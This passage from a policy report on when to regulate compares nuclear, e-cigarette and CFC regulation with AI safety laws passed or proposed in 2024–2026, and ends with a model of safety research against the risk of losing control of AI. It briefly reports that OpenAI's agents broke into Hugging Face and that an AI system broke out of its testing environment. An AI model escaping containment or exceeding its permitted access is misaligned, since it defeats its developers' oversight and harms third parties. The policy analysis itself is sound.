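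After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, NRC officials relied on several of these grounds. An NRC list of orders shows that in 2012 the commission required certain reactors to install reliable vents as a matter of adequate protection. It also ordered better instruments for spent fuel pools under an administrative exemption. In 2013 it required stronger vents as an improvement that justified its cost, based on both numerical and qualitative arguments. But in 2015 the commissioners dropped a proposal to require vent filters, whose benefits had looked small compared with their cost in staff calculations.

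The backfit rule is a compromise between exempting existing plants and treating them like new ones. Its effect on safety is hard to measure, since there is no record of the demands officials chose not to make because they expected to fail its test. A similar rule for AI might obstruct regulators much more. Nobody can estimate how much a new safeguard reduces the chance of an AI disaster as confidently as nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail, so a regulator that had to prove its case in numbers might be unable to demand anything.

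### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

American regulators tried to stop e-cigarettes when the industry was small. Around 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began detaining imported shipments as unapproved drug devices. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the agency had to treat e-cigarettes as tobacco products unless sellers made medical claims. The FDA then took until May 2016 to issue a rule bringing them under the tobacco law.

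That rule covered about 25,000 products, including cigars and pipe tobacco. Makers of new products needed permission before selling them. Products already on sale in August 2016 could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due in August 2018 for most e-cigarettes. The FDA postponed that deadline by three months in May 2017, then moved it to 2022 in August 2017. The leading manufacturers' sales rose from about $300 million in 2015 to about $2 billion in 2018, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

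Health organisations and several paediatricians sued the FDA. In May 2019 a judge found that the agency had exceeded its authority and that its delay had played a role in the rise in youth use, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). In its remedy order that July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland gave manufacturers ten months to apply. The court later added 120 days because of the coronavirus outbreak, moving the final deadline to September 2020 (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2020).

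The youth use figures below come from the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, which took place in the first half of each of these years.

| Year | High school students who had used e-cigarettes in the past 30 days | Deadline at the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11.3% | None until the rule in May |
| 2017 | 11.7% | August 2018, then November 2018 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | August 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | August 2022 |
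| 2020 | 19.6% | May 2020 |

Keeping to the FDA's original timetable wouldn't have removed companies' products before either of the two large increases in youth use. The 2018 increase came before the original deadline, and a product could then have stayed on sale for another year during the FDA's review. Youth use did rise when the FDA postponed the deadline and fall when the court restored the pressure on companies, and the postponement may have encouraged them to keep marketing to teenagers.

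The fall in 2020 also came before the new deadline. It followed several other events, including an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping, a rise in the legal age for buying tobacco, and restrictions on flavoured cartridges. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 7.8 per cent, though changes in the survey make comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

The case is better evidence about how firms treat deadlines. The judge found a "shockingly low rate of filings" and thought that without a deadline the industry would use every available delay. The FDA had offered to help companies with applications and had already authorised more than a thousand tobacco products under the same law. The manufacturers resembled the firms that decline to prepare in Gersbach and Glazer's account, except that they could also keep selling while they waited.

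Dependence affected the outcome too. The plaintiffs wanted a four-month deadline, but the FDA warned that if e-cigarettes suddenly disappeared, former smokers who were addicted to nicotine might go back to cigarettes. It also expected that deadline to produce between 5,424 and 6,764 applications at once, according to the trade publication CSP Daily News. The judge accepted the FDA's alternative of ten months, although he noted there was too little evidence to say whether e-cigarettes helped people quit.

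By September 2020 companies had applied for permission to sell more than 6.5 million products, many of them varieties of flavoured liquid. The FDA rejected most of them, and by mid-2024 it had authorised 34 e-cigarette products. Many others remained on sale illegally, and the agency struggled to enforce a rule that would have required a few dozen reviews in 2010.

### Why DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol

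Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont responded. The company had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. Meanwhile it asked for a delay of two or three years, and a spokesman warned that industries involving CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

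Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. The consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, other companies followed, and the US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, since most European governments still allowed CFCs in sprays.

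Regulation of the remaining uses then stalled. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the restrictions and eventually banning CFCs. Producers and their customers formed an association to resist, public interest declined, and new scientific reports predicted less damage than earlier ones had. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. The company announced its support for international limits in September 1986, while scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the hole.

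Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's commercial interests help explain the change. CFCs were no longer very profitable, partly because the loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Nobody would pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. An international treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors, and DuPont preferred a treaty to the stricter American law it expected otherwise.

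*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s. This contradicts the popular explanation that DuPont wanted a CFC ban because its patents were expiring.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont had wanted a slower transition. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000.

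Customers had less reason to resist because even an expensive substitute for CFCs would add little to the price of a product. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9 to its cost. Owners of existing equipment were more worried, because they had billions of dollars' worth of machines that needed CFCs. A gradual phase-out allowed most owners to keep using their machines until the machines wore out, with recycled CFCs for repairs.

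People disagree about whether the substitutes came before the treaty. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth says that DuPont identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It concludes that the opportunity existed only because of the technology. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the treaty itself increased research on alternatives. In an earlier draft, patents on substitutes rose by 400 per cent compared with those on chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone.

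DuPont had identified promising substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s but had not turned them into affordable products, and it had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars doing so without a market. Knowing that substitutes were possible made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept, and the treaty then made companies develop them. A frontier AI developer would be in a similar position if it knew how to build a safer model but customers wouldn't pay for it until a law banned the riskier one.

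The Montreal Protocol ended 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). But it came too late to prevent much of the damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not recover until around 2066.

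### Cases chosen with hindsight

These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write about late regulation mostly when it followed serious harm. If a government doesn't regulate a product and the product turns out to be safe, there is no late rule to study.

When rules come early, it is hard to tell afterward which ones were necessary. Suppose governments restrict 100 new technologies, ten of which would otherwise have caused a disaster. If the rules work, a historian later finds 100 technologies and no disasters, and can't tell the 90 unnecessary rules from the ten that prevented disasters. Likewise, we can't tell from the absence of a recombinant DNA outbreak whether the 1976 guidelines prevented one. Later experiments suggest that most of the precautions were unnecessary, but scientists had that evidence only after running the experiments.

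Early rules that block useful products are also easy to forget, because the people who would have benefited usually don't know it. FM radio was an exception, because its inventor complained when regulators held it back for years over fears of interference. Golden Rice is a much more serious example. In 2000 scientists announced that they had engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because of the delay in approving the rice. Using an option-value model, they calculated that waiting would have made sense only if regulators thought the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year.

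Regulation caused only part of the delay. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and breeders later struggled to produce varieties that farmers would want to grow. So 1.4 million is probably too high an estimate of the loss caused by the rules alone. Even a fraction of it would be a very large loss from a precaution against harms that nobody had demonstrated.

A premature rule can also require technology that isn't ready. In 1990 California required car makers to sell some zero-emission vehicles from 1998. Stavins reports an estimate that spreading the cost of these vehicles over all new cars would have cut sales by 2 to 3 per cent. Drivers would have kept older cars for longer, and the extra pollution would have exceeded what the electric cars prevented. The state dropped the 1998 requirement before it took effect.

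Comparing whole industries, such as coal power and spray cans, can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of their other differences. Comparisons within an industry are more reliable. Old and new boilers burned the same fuel in the same country, and spray cans and refrigerators used the same chemicals.

### Substitutes and spared assets

Late rules succeeded more often when people had a substitute or when the rule spared what they already owned, and this held within the industries as well as between them. CFCs disappeared from American spray cans years before refrigerators because other propellants were available. The 1977 coal standards applied to plants that companies had not yet built. When a late rule threatened products that people were using and had no agreed replacement for, as with e-cigarettes, the regulator kept extending the deadline.

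Exempting existing coal boilers from new rules cost up to $2.5 billion a year. Stavins expects such exemptions to cost more when equipment lasts a long time and when newer equipment is much cleaner than old. Both are true of coal boilers.

Customers replace AI models within months, and the newest models may be the most dangerous. So exempting models already on sale would probably do less damage than the coal exemption did, even if it persuaded some customers to keep an old model for longer. Exempting existing data centres from a security requirement would be more like the coal case, because the buildings last for decades.

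## What does the record of AI safety laws show about timing?

American states have found it easier to pass AI safety laws in 2026 than they did in 2024, even though the leading developers now earn many times as much, so developers do not simply become harder to regulate as they grow. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subject.

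The revenue figures below are annual rates. OpenAI's come from its finance chief and, for August 2026, from press reports. Anthropic's come from its announcements and, for 2026, from its quarterly revenue multiplied by four. For months without a figure, the table gives a limit or a range.

| Date | Legal event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Up to $6 billion | Up to $1 billion |
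| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Up to $6 billion | Up to $1 billion |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | $6 billion to $20 billion | Over $5 billion |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | $6 billion to $20 billion | Over $5 billion |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Over $20 billion | Over $5 billion |
| By early June 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 | Over $20 billion | $46 billion |
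| August 2026 | The EU can enforce its duties for general-purpose models | Over $40 billion | $68 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the last row is at least 68 times what it was at the time of the veto, and the company is subject to more binding law than it was then. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Callander's race between regulators and industry. But the oldest law in the table also grants the strongest powers, so the content of the laws matters more than their number.

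### Who can stop a model?

Each measure below requires developers to disclose something about their safety work. SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). The measures differ much more in who checks the developer's work and what happens if that work is bad.

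| Law or bill | Stage | Outside audits | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly | Court orders against serious threats |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | None | Fines of up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Fines of up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | None, but officials can test a model | Withdrawal of the model |
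| FRONTIER Act | In a committee of Congress | Yearly | Suspension of the model |

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. According to Mondaq, its law also makes developers report critical incidents within 72 hours and send officials regular assessments of catastrophic risk. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that the audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

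The maximum fine under Illinois's law, $3 million, equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. When Anthropic's sales were $1 billion a year, it would have equalled about a day's worth. A fixed fine therefore deters a company less as it grows, unless legislators keep raising it. The EU's maximum fine for breaching these duties is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $68 billion, that would be about $2 billion.

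The EU is also the only one of these authorities that can already order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. Its legislators agreed on that power when the industry was small, which fits the claim that early rules can be stronger. But none of the largest developers has its headquarters in the EU, so European politicians had fewer local jobs to worry about. Similarly, within the United States, California, where most of the leading developers are based, settled for requiring disclosure, while Illinois, where none are based, also required audits. This fits Callander's view that it matters where an industry's voters live, though it's hard to conclude much from so few places.

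The weaker laws may also have helped the stronger ones to pass. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes how New York copied much of California's approach, Illinois added audits to it, and a federal draft then built on the Illinois audits. By then, developers had written the plans that an auditor would check.

### What lawmakers cut from SB 1047 and RAISE

SB 1047 originally gave the state more ways to intervene. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version with a new state division to oversee frontier models. That version also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

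In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove or modify the bill's "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a developer before its model had hurt anyone. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company thought guidance from the new division would be too inflexible for a technology at such an early stage. This objection is an example of Collingridge's problem of ignorance, and it came from a company that the bill would regulate.

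The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made large changes on 15 August. He dropped the new division, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard developers had to meet, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a list by the bill's sponsors, adds that the bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies. A court could still order a developer to stop something that threatened irreparable injury.

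Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though it still objected to some of its remaining enforcement powers. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, reported that both houses passed the bill at the end of August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

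New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed at her request to replace much of the text with language close to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million and replaced a test based on training costs with one based on revenue. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law, but tracing specific cuts to individual companies is harder than in California, where Anthropic put its requests in writing.

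Both bills lost much of the state's power to intervene before a disaster. California's bill was weakened when Anthropic earned at most $1 billion a year, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. So the industry's growth can't be the whole reason American states have no power to stop a model, since they also failed to get that power when the industry was small.

### Thresholds that bind only after growth

SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold spares start-ups costs they can't afford and removes a large group of potential opponents. It also means the duties begin only after a developer has become commercially important, when any resistance that comes with size may already have formed.

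The delay can be long for a fast-growing company because SB 53's revenue test is based on the previous year. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and its revenue then grows fourteenfold in a year, about as fast as Anthropic's did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. It would earn $4.2 billion in 2027 and still not have to publish a safety plan until 2028. Smaller frontier developers do have lighter duties under SB 53, such as reporting critical incidents.

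Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A company like that could train a very capable model while staying below any revenue threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal rules for frontier developers, partly corrects this by counting spending. A "large" developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed outside assessors would also examine "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. But a developer must meet both conditions, so one with no revenue would not be audited however much it spent.

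Under the bill, officials could raise these thresholds but never lower them. The same is true of the bill's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Even at Barnett's lowest rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could train an equally dangerous model two years from now with about a ninth as many calculations, and the law wouldn't apply. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can raise or lower it.

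### Start dates that move

Most AI laws take effect some time after they pass, so that companies can prepare and officials can write the details. A later start can also win votes, because legislators can support the law without disrupting anyone immediately. But the delay could give opponents a second chance to weaken the law.

SB 53 took effect on schedule, three months after Newsom signed it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also began on time, a year after the AI Act entered into force. Other laws have been delayed. California's SB 942, passed in 2024 to help people recognise AI-generated content, was due to take effect in January 2026, but a second law moved the date to August, according to Orzechowski and colleagues. Colorado's 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people still hadn't taken effect in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI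 Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

The two sets of duties that started on time apply mainly to a small number of model developers. The delayed duties cover many more companies, including some that only use AI. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a rule is more likely to be delayed when thousands of ordinary businesses have to change what they do than when a few very rich developers have to publish documents.

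### How the EU's postponement creates exemptions

The largest delay so far is to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the Omnibus postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

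TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an opinion piece by an executive at the AI chip company SambaNova, explains that technical standards were missing and national authorities weren't prepared. These are good reasons for a delay, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. Companies help write European standards, so they could cause the sort of delay that Gersbach and Glazer describe, but slow committees are enough to explain this one.

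The delay will still have effects after the new deadline because a transitional clause in the 2024 Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but the exemption for private companies has no end date. The Commission proposed moving the exemption's cut-off date along with the start date of the duties, and the following examples assume that it moved.

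Suppose a bank begins using a new credit-scoring system in March 2027 and keeps it for ten years without a significant change. The duties would have covered the system from its first day under the original timetable, but they will never cover it under the new one. The new timetable exempts systems that reach the market between August 2026 and December 2027, and systems in regulated products that do so between August 2027 and August 2028.

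Suppose companies introduce 100 high-risk systems a month and use each for five years. They would introduce 1,600 during the sixteen-month delay. If the duties applied to all of them from December 2027, each system would go unregulated for eight months on average, or 12,800 months in total. With the exemption in the transitional clause, each would go unregulated for all 60 months, or 96,000 in total, which is seven and a half times as long.

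The exemption also rewards companies for launching before the deadline and leaving the design unchanged, much as owners of old American coal plants avoided modifications that would have brought them under the new rules. Software makers usually want to update their products, so many systems will probably lose the exemption sooner than the coal plants did. But a company might delay a useful safety improvement because it would count as a significant change.

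The clause for general-purpose models is much tighter. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and developers will have replaced most of them by then.

### Writing a rule early for a later trigger

One answer to Callander's race is to pass a strict rule while the industry is weak, but have it take effect only after a specified trigger. The rule might apply once a developer's revenue or the computing power used to build a model passes a threshold, or once a test produces a dangerous result.

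Such a rule should meet little resistance at first. Suppose a rule will cost a developer $50 million a year forever, and the developer discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year. Avoiding the rule is worth $500 million if it applies now, but about $193 million if it applies only in ten years. A start-up with a one-in-ten chance of ever growing large enough to trigger the delayed rule should value avoiding it at only about $19 million, and probably has better uses for its money than lobbying against it.

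If the start-up reaches the trigger, escaping the rule will be worth $500 million to it, and it will be able to pay for a campaign. The legislators who voted for the rule may have left office, and their successors will have to deal with the disruption. They could turn against the rule even without lobbying, because a rule that seemed sensible ten years earlier may now stop a product that millions of people use. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Gans noticed.

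Even so, the US Senate's 60-vote requirement protects an existing law from repeal, and would also protect the agency Callander proposes. A short postponement is a greater danger than repeal because it looks modest and legislators can grant it again.

A voluntary version of such a trigger failed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Customers couldn't hold Anthropic to the pledge, whereas a company bound by a law has to persuade other people to change that law.

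An expiry date favors a rule's opponents. The first version of the federal bill, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would have ended its audit and disclosure duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The expiry would help if the duties turned out to be a mistake, but their supporters would have to win the same votes again in 2029 or later, against an industry that might be several times larger.

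### When weak rules for downstream firms reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that starting with modest duties for the companies that build applications on top of AI models, and leaving the model developers for later, can make the final product less safe than having no rule. This approach may still seem safer politically.

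In the paper's model, a developer first builds some safety into a general-purpose model. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can add more. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Suppose, for example, that they split the revenue equally and customers pay 20 for each unit of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds, so five units cost 25.

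| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety of final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Specialist must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Developer must reach 6, specialist 12 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

Without a rule, each company adds 5 units of safety. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product up to 8, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist will still have to reach that level. The developer's half of the revenue falls from 100 to 80, but it saves the 25 it was spending. The specialist makes much less money but continues, since it still earns a profit of 16. The product ends up with 8 units of safety instead of 10.

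A rule that applies to both companies can leave both better off. Each normally receives only half the revenue from any safety it adds, so each adds too little. When the law requires both to add more safety, customers pay more and the companies share the gain.

The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. They find that weak rules for specialists backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that, without a rule, the developer would have invested in some safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one simulation with three specialists, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

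The result depends on customers paying for safety. A hospital may pay more for a model that makes fewer medical errors, but few customers will pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. If developers invest in preventing that kind of misuse mainly because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, a weak rule for hospitals gives them little reason to stop.

The order in which rules arrive still matters. The EU regulated model developers first and postponed many of the duties of companies that build or use high-risk systems, so it has avoided the arrangement that backfires in the theoretical model. The United States could end up with that arrangement if Congress stopped states from regulating developers, let them keep regulating use, and did not replace the rules it removed.

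### Congress and the state laws

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, a step lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In November 2025 President Trump demanded a single federal standard, and in December he issued an executive order towards one (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). An executive order can't override state laws by itself.

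Delay is also a problem for people who want Congress to preempt state AI laws. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). State laws gain officials, auditors and politicians who want to keep them, so delay can entrench regulation just as it can entrench an industry.

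The June 2026 compromise draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models, while requiring audits of large developers every six months. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

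Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills and introduced the safety part in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could follow it with a 90-day order and renew that order as often as necessary, making a new written finding each time.

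A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the threat of prison would probably have more effect than the fine.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Anthropic could have gone to court over the export control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, if the government's main reason for the order was such a risk. The new power would be more secure than an improvised one but also easier to contest, because the developer could demand a hearing and see the evidence.

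The bill hasn't become law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package that the House could vote on in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they would need to pass a bill without Republican votes, and Trump could still veto it.

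The White House has preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord of 29 September, which is voluntary, doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an evaluator and a method that suit it.

The accord's text does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). If the companies hire evaluators and set up board committees on safety in the meantime, a law that required the same things would cost them little. But politicians could also treat the accord as a reason to do nothing. The accord is too recent to tell which effect will be stronger.

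### Did the incidents of 2026 make the difference?

Most of the new AI safety laws came before incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so fear of such incidents cannot fully explain the new interest in regulation. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, and Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 before the federal draft appeared on 4 June. The public already wanted more regulation too. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, in a survey from earlier in 2026, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

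Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to such cybersecurity risks. Officials responded to evidence of what a model could do, before anyone had reported serious damage.

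The July break-in gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors an argument for the bill, but it probably had little effect on the text. Introducing the bill on 23 July, Representative Erin Houchin said that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is dated 22 July, only two days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Its emergency powers alone fill about sixteen pages, so the drafters must have written most of them before the incident became a political issue.

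The incidents also didn't quickly produce a binding national law. The White House responded to a summer of bad news with the voluntary accord, and by 1 December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. The EU's postponement took effect about two weeks after the break-in, although the duties it delayed have little to do with escaping agents. The incidents may matter more in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the poll can't separate fear of rogue agents from anger about electricity bills.

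The incidents are hard to separate from the industry's growth, because growth makes incidents more likely. A developer with more money trains more capable agents and runs more of them, so more can go wrong. Similarly, pollution from car exhaust increased as people drove more.

The best comparison is probably 2025, when OpenAI's revenue more than tripled and there was no incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Two states passed safety laws that year, so legislators evidently don't need a disaster or a small industry to require disclosure. No American legislature has passed a law written to let officials suspend a frontier model, either when the industry was small or since the incidents of 2026.

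## At what stage of AI development does a requirement prevent the most harm?

Legislators may find a safety requirement easy to pass at a stage when it does little good. To prevent the most harm, developers have to do safety work early enough to protect people from dangerous models, but late enough for the work to apply to those models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts numbers on this choice. (Li Gan is a different economist from Joshua Gans, whose models of learning through use appeared earlier.)

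### A year of safety research first

In Gan's model, a leading developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models stronger (capability research), and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less likely to cause a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of this risk builds up with each month a model is in use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, no matter how slowly the developer takes it.

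The regulator wants to promise that the danger in any month will stay below a set limit, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival abroad take the lead. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The scenario starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with about three quarters of the danger in the last three months. The permitted delay extends the 18 months to 30.

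Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Gan works out a "fitted" productivity for safety research from forecasters' judgments. At that productivity, each halving takes just under three months if all computing power goes to safety, and the whole task takes 17.2 months. If productivity is below 0.57 times the fitted value, the task takes more than 30 months and no rule can fulfill both promises.

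Those 17.2 months leave no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore proposes that the developer spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so research that would have taken half of the developer's computing power now takes only an eighth, and the developer puts the other seven eighths into safety.

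Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent at that level and 2 per cent at the fitted value. The 75 per cent chance under full speed assumes the fitted value and would be higher if safety research were less productive, so comparing 8 with 75 per cent somewhat understates how much the policy reduces the risk.

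### Thirty months without customers

Under the policy, customers get nothing from AI services for the first 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have got, because the services are worth far more in the later years.

A developer might not survive five years without sales. Anthropic had about $237 billion after its share sale, but it has committed to roughly $246 billion in computing payments over the 30 months from October 2026, and salaries would add to that. A policy that costs society fairly little over five years could therefore bankrupt the company that has to follow it, unless its suppliers or the government agreed to wait for their money or share the cost.

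If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted value, a version of the rule that took much less from customers would be enough. The developer would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 39 per cent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the value over five years, but about half of the value over two years. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent. Better measurements of what safety research achieves would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose under a strict rule.

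A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a requirement under which the developer keeps capability research at full speed and takes the extra computing power for safety from what it uses to serve customers. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of their average use during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower.

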